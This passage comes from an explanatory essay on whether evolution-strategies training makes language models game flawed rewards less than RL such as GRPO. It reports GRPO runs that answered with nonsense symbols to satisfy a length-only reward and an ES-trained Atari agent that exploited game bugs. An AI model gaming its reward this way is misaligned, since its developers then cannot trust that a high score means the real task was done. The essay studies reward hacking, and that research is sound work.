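| Peak | Height | Width | Blurred height, $\sigma = 0.05$ | Blurred height, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hill | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Narrow exploit | 3 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.49 |
| Broad exploit | 1.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.48 |

The narrow exploit beats the honest hill until the noise $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.14. The broad exploit is both taller and wider than the honest hill, so it wins at both settings, and more noise can't change that.

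In one dimension, a narrower exploit can also stay higher than the honest hill under any amount of blurring. If it is three times as tall and half as wide, its blurred height at $\sigma = 0.3$ is 2.57, compared with 0.96 for the honest hill. But each additional direction in which the parameters have to be right multiplies the height by another factor of $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. With ten such directions, the exploit drops to 0.64 and the honest hill to 0.65. With twenty, they drop to 0.14 and 0.42. A language model has billions of parameters, so an exploit that needs only slightly more precision than the honest solution could lose nearly all its advantage. Blurring likewise penalizes an honest solution that needs more precision than the exploit.

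Blurring also widens a peak. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the narrow exploit's width grows from 0.05 to 0.30, so its slope affects the search from about six times as far away. In 2017, Lehman and colleagues tested ES on an artificial landscape with a gap where the score was zero. An ordinary gradient method stopped at the edge, but ES with wide noise ($\sigma = 0.18$) crossed because some of its copies landed on the far side. When there was nothing beyond the gap, ES stayed where it was. On another landscape, a row of small peaks led towards a much higher one. ES with wide noise passed over the small peaks, while the gradient method got stuck on the first.

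Wide noise penalizes fragile solutions, but it also extends the search's reach. If a broad exploit lies beyond the gap, ES can find it even though gradient descent would have missed it.

The preference for robust solutions also depends on keeping the noise level $\sigma$ fixed. Some relatives of ES adjust $\sigma$ during the search. In the one-parameter example, a search that shrank $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.05 could settle on the narrow exploit.

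### One lucky copy

A commenter on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, a LessWrong post about Qiu and colleagues' work, warns that if one copy in 1,000 happens to find an exploit with an enormous reward, it could dominate the update and pull the search towards itself.

Normalizing the scores limits this pull. If one copy out of 30 finds the exploit and the other 29 tie, that copy's $Z$ is $\sqrt{29} \approx 5.4$, however large its reward. Qiu and colleagues usually set the step size $\alpha$ to half of $\sigma$, which moves the parameters about 9% of the way towards that copy.

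Whether the search then moves towards the exploit depends on how broad the exploit is. Suppose it works whenever the noise in one particular direction exceeds two standard deviations. About 2.3% of copies find it before the update and about 3.7% after, so the search has started moving towards it. If the exploit instead needs precise values in thousands of directions, the next round of copies will almost certainly miss it, because two random changes in a space that large are almost never alike.

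### Do the trained networks end up robust?

The early evidence comes from the humanoid walking test in the first section, where random changes harmed networks trained by ES less than those trained by a genetic algorithm or TRPO. Lehman and colleagues tested ten networks from each method, making 1,000 randomly altered copies of each and dividing the median copy's score by the original's. ES's networks kept a larger share of their score than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks were altered only with the noise used in their own training, which was about a ninth as large.

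TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never alters parameters at random. Evidently, a gradient method can find fairly robust solutions without optimizing for robustness. Lehman and colleagues left open whether robustness to parameter changes leads to any other kind of robustness.

Those networks had 167,000 parameters and ES used 10,000 trials a round, so the result may not carry over to 30 copies of a model with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that as the number of parameters grows, ES becomes equivalent to finite differences, a standard way of estimating a gradient from small changes. If the noise is small enough, both methods then follow the ordinary gradient, and ES has no special preference for robust solutions. According to the paper, ES is unlikely to work with noise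 too large for this to hold. For a similar reason, some of the LessWrong commenters doubted that ES would game its reward less than RL.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, including Qiu, report evidence on both sides. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku grids and an arithmetic game called Countdown. They saved the model at intervals and scored 300 altered copies of each saved version at several noise levels.

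Before training, the altered copies scored about the same on average as the model itself, so the model started in a region where the score was fairly flat. After 100 rounds, noise consistently lowered the score, and after 500 it did so more strongly. On Sudoku, the copies at the noise level used in training scored several standard deviations below the unaltered model. Yet the model kept improving, even in rounds where every copy scored worse than the unaltered model.

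This suggests that the noise was too large to ignore, contrary to the 2020 paper's expectation. It also counts against the idea that ES finishes on a plateau. (It doesn't show that the solution is a narrow spike. Every copy scores lower than the top of a rounded hill, and several standard deviations may be a small drop if the copies all score alike.)

ES can improve a model even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the original, because the update uses only relative scores. In a very large space, random changes of a given $\sigma$ all have nearly the same length, so curvature that is equal in every direction lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount. This shared loss cancels out when the scores are normalized, so it doesn't push the search in any direction. ES moves towards flatter ground only if the copies on one side lose less than those on the other.

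Dailey and colleagues also found that changes that did relatively well at high noise tended to do relatively well at low noise. The blurred and sharp scores therefore mostly improved in the same directions, so the blurring was less able to move ES away from where a gradient method would go. They did not run the same test on a model trained with RL, so ES may still have produced the more robust model.

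Setting the noise level with safety in mind would be difficult. When the team reduced $\sigma$ to between a tenth and a quarter of its usual value, more of the copies beat the original, but training made much less progress because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from random variation.

### The conciseness test

The main direct evidence that ES games its reward less than RL comes from one experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to give short answers. The reward was

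$$R = -\,\lvert \text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer} \rvert$$

with length counted in characters. The training set had just two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". The reward ignores content, so any single character earns full marks on the first question.

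The researchers compared ES with the RL method GRPO. Each method ran for 1,000 rounds, with 30 responses per question in each round. The researchers repeated each setting four times and tested the trained models on eight new questions. For GRPO, they also varied a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The table rescales the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

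| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

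With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. ES never did, although nothing in its reward discouraged it. At a reward of about 0.88, ES had moved a fifth as far from the original model as GRPO with the largest penalty in the table.

The averages exclude runs that gamed the reward, so the first two rows don't show how often GRPO runs did this or how much they gained from it.

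The experiment is also small, with 12 ES runs (four at each of three noise settings), none of which gamed the reward. If ES gamed this reward in 20% of runs, 12 runs would still all be free of gaming about 7% of the time. The LessWrong post about the first version of the paper (September 2025) mentions a couple of examples of gaming under ES, but the February 2026 version reports none.

The search also didn't reach the maximum reward. At a score of 0.919, the average answer was still about 160 characters from the right length, and a longer run might have found the exploit. But GRPO gamed the reward at similar average scores, so falling short of the maximum doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

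GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 scored nearly as well as the better ES setting and showed no gaming either. ES was more practical in this test because it didn't require finding the right penalty first. That could matter a great deal on a task where gaming is harder to spot than a string of symbols.

Qiu and colleagues still listed a lower tendency to reward hack among the advantages of ES when they presented the work at ICML 2026. No later study seems to have repeated the conciseness test or compared the two methods on another flawed reward.

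### Two explanations for the clean runs

Qiu and colleagues mainly credit the averaging, arguing that hacked solutions are usually isolated. They say the smoothing effect still lacks direct evidence.

The conciseness test doesn't fit that explanation well. In the example with three peaks, blurring helps because it lowers the score of an exploit that would otherwise beat the honest solution. In the conciseness test, the exploit can't score higher, because a correct answer of the right length already gets full marks. Both solutions can reach the same score, so blurring favours whichever has the broader peak. A model that answers every question with a symbol might be very robust, since it doesn't need to understand the question.

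Their other explanation is that GRPO is more likely than ES to produce rare tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GRPO generates text by choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a nonsense symbol has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at each step, it will turn up in about 2% of 200-token answers, and training can then reinforce it. ES adds random noise to the parameters once and then always takes the most probable token, so the same symbol appears only if the noise happens to make it the top choice.

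The two explanations make different predictions. If the reach explanation is right, sampling less randomly during RL should also reduce gaming, and ES should lose its advantage wherever the exploit is already the model's most likely behaviour. If the exploits are isolated, ES should keep its advantage in both cases, but lose it when $\sigma$ is very small. Qiu and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the explanations, because ES differed from GRPO in both respects at every setting.

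### Large updates and forgetting

The low KL divergence in the conciseness test suggests that ES disturbs a model less than RL does, but two later studies found that ES can disturb a model's other abilities more.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn: Countdown, maths, chemistry and reading comprehension. ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far in total.

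Nearly all of that distance was a random walk. With only 30 copies to learn from, ES can't tell which of the billions of small changes in each copy helped, so it keeps a little of everything. If $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of rounds, the expected distance is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

With Hoy and colleagues' settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 rounds per task), this gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. Dailey and colleagues' simplified model similarly implies that, in a single update of a model with 7 billion parameters, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

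The random part does little harm to the task being trained because most directions barely affect it, but the same changes can affect other tasks. Hoy and colleagues measured how far each round of training shifted the model's answers on the other three tasks, relative to the shift on the task it was learning. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely across its three runs (standard deviation 0.41). On the first task alone, ES had the lower KL divergence, 0.21 nats compared with 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the conciseness test. That test measured divergence only on eight simple questions much like the training ones, so it would have missed most changes elsewhere.

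After all four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, the ES model gained 2.2 percentage points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a larger loss. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed steady under GRPO. After 500 rounds, the ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model. This evidence comes from one small model and one older ability. They also failed to reproduce Qiu and colleagues' finding that ES beats GRPO on Countdown. GRPO was slightly ahead on almost every task, and far ahead on Countdown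 with a small Llama model, 37.6% to 15.2%.

Neither study tested gaming, because both rewarded correct answers. Forgetting lowers the true reward without raising the proxy, so it isn't an exploit. But a designer who chose ES to avoid gaming could still get a model that has lost abilities the reward didn't measure.

Stopping early would prevent much of the damage. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, Countdown accuracy had nearly levelled off by round 200, while HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. Hoy and colleagues found that training for 300 rounds per task gave the best accuracy on each task alone but clearly harmed performance on tasks learned earlier. Training for 100 rounds mostly avoided this. The section on satisficing describes a similar stopping rule, which ends training when the proxy rises too slowly for the distance travelled, but it measures distance in behaviour instead of parameters.

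### Are exploits narrow?

A preference for robust solutions helps only if exploits are more fragile than intended solutions. Some probably are, such as the collision error that some of Sims's jumping creatures triggered. But many of the exploits in earlier sections were simpler than the intended behaviour, and a network probably needs less precision to make a body fall over than to make it walk.

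An agent trained with ES to play the Atari game Q\*bert is a clear counterexample. In their collection of evolutionary surprises, Lehman and colleagues describe how it found two bugs in the game despite the noise in the search. Exploiting one of them earned nearly a million points.

A large enough reward can make up for a solution's fragility. If honest play earned 10,000 points and exploiting a bug earned a million, the copies around the bug-exploiting solution would have the higher average score even if only one in 50 could trigger the bug. The version of ES used for the Q\*bert agent also followed only its best-scoring copies, which makes it more tolerant of fragile solutions than a version that weighs every copy. A cap on the score would help because it would stop a few huge rewards from outweighing many failures.

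In another case from the same collection, robots that had to find a light evolved to spin as they moved. Spinning was easy to find because a large part of the search space produces it. The search favoured a broad solution here too, but this time the solution happened to work.

Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku results suggest that honest skill can be the delicate solution. The untrained model was bad at Sudoku and barely affected by noise, but noise hurt it more as it improved. Suppose we swap the labels in the earlier example, so that the honest solution has height 3 and width 0.05, and an exploit has height 1 and width 1. ES with $\sigma = 0.3$ then favors the exploit, while a more precise search finds the honest solution.

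The picture of separate peaks may also be misleading for language models. Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of their ES and GRPO models in different proportions, and the mixtures all stayed accurate. The two methods had moved in almost perpendicular directions but reached different parts of one connected region. None of the tasks had a known exploit, so it isn't clear whether a gamed solution would lie in the same region.

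Gradient methods can also look for robust solutions, with the same limitation. Sharpness-aware training favours parameters whose worst nearby score is high. In the original example, the worst score within 0.3 of the centre is 0.96 for the honest hill, almost 0 for the narrow exploit and 1.48 for the broad exploit, so this criterion would still favour the broad exploit. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) mentions such methods as one approach to hacking and proposes another, which treats hacking as drift away from a trusted path of learning and projects each RL update back onto that path. This approach doesn't depend on exploits being narrow, but the designer needs a reason to trust the path.

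A LessWrong commenter suggested testing the premise directly by measuring the reward around solutions that already game it. Researchers could take the GRPO models that learned to answer in nonsense symbols, add noise at the level ES uses, and see how quickly the reward falls compared with honest models that started at the same score. If the reward fell no faster for the models that game it, the blurring could not explain why ES avoided such solutions.
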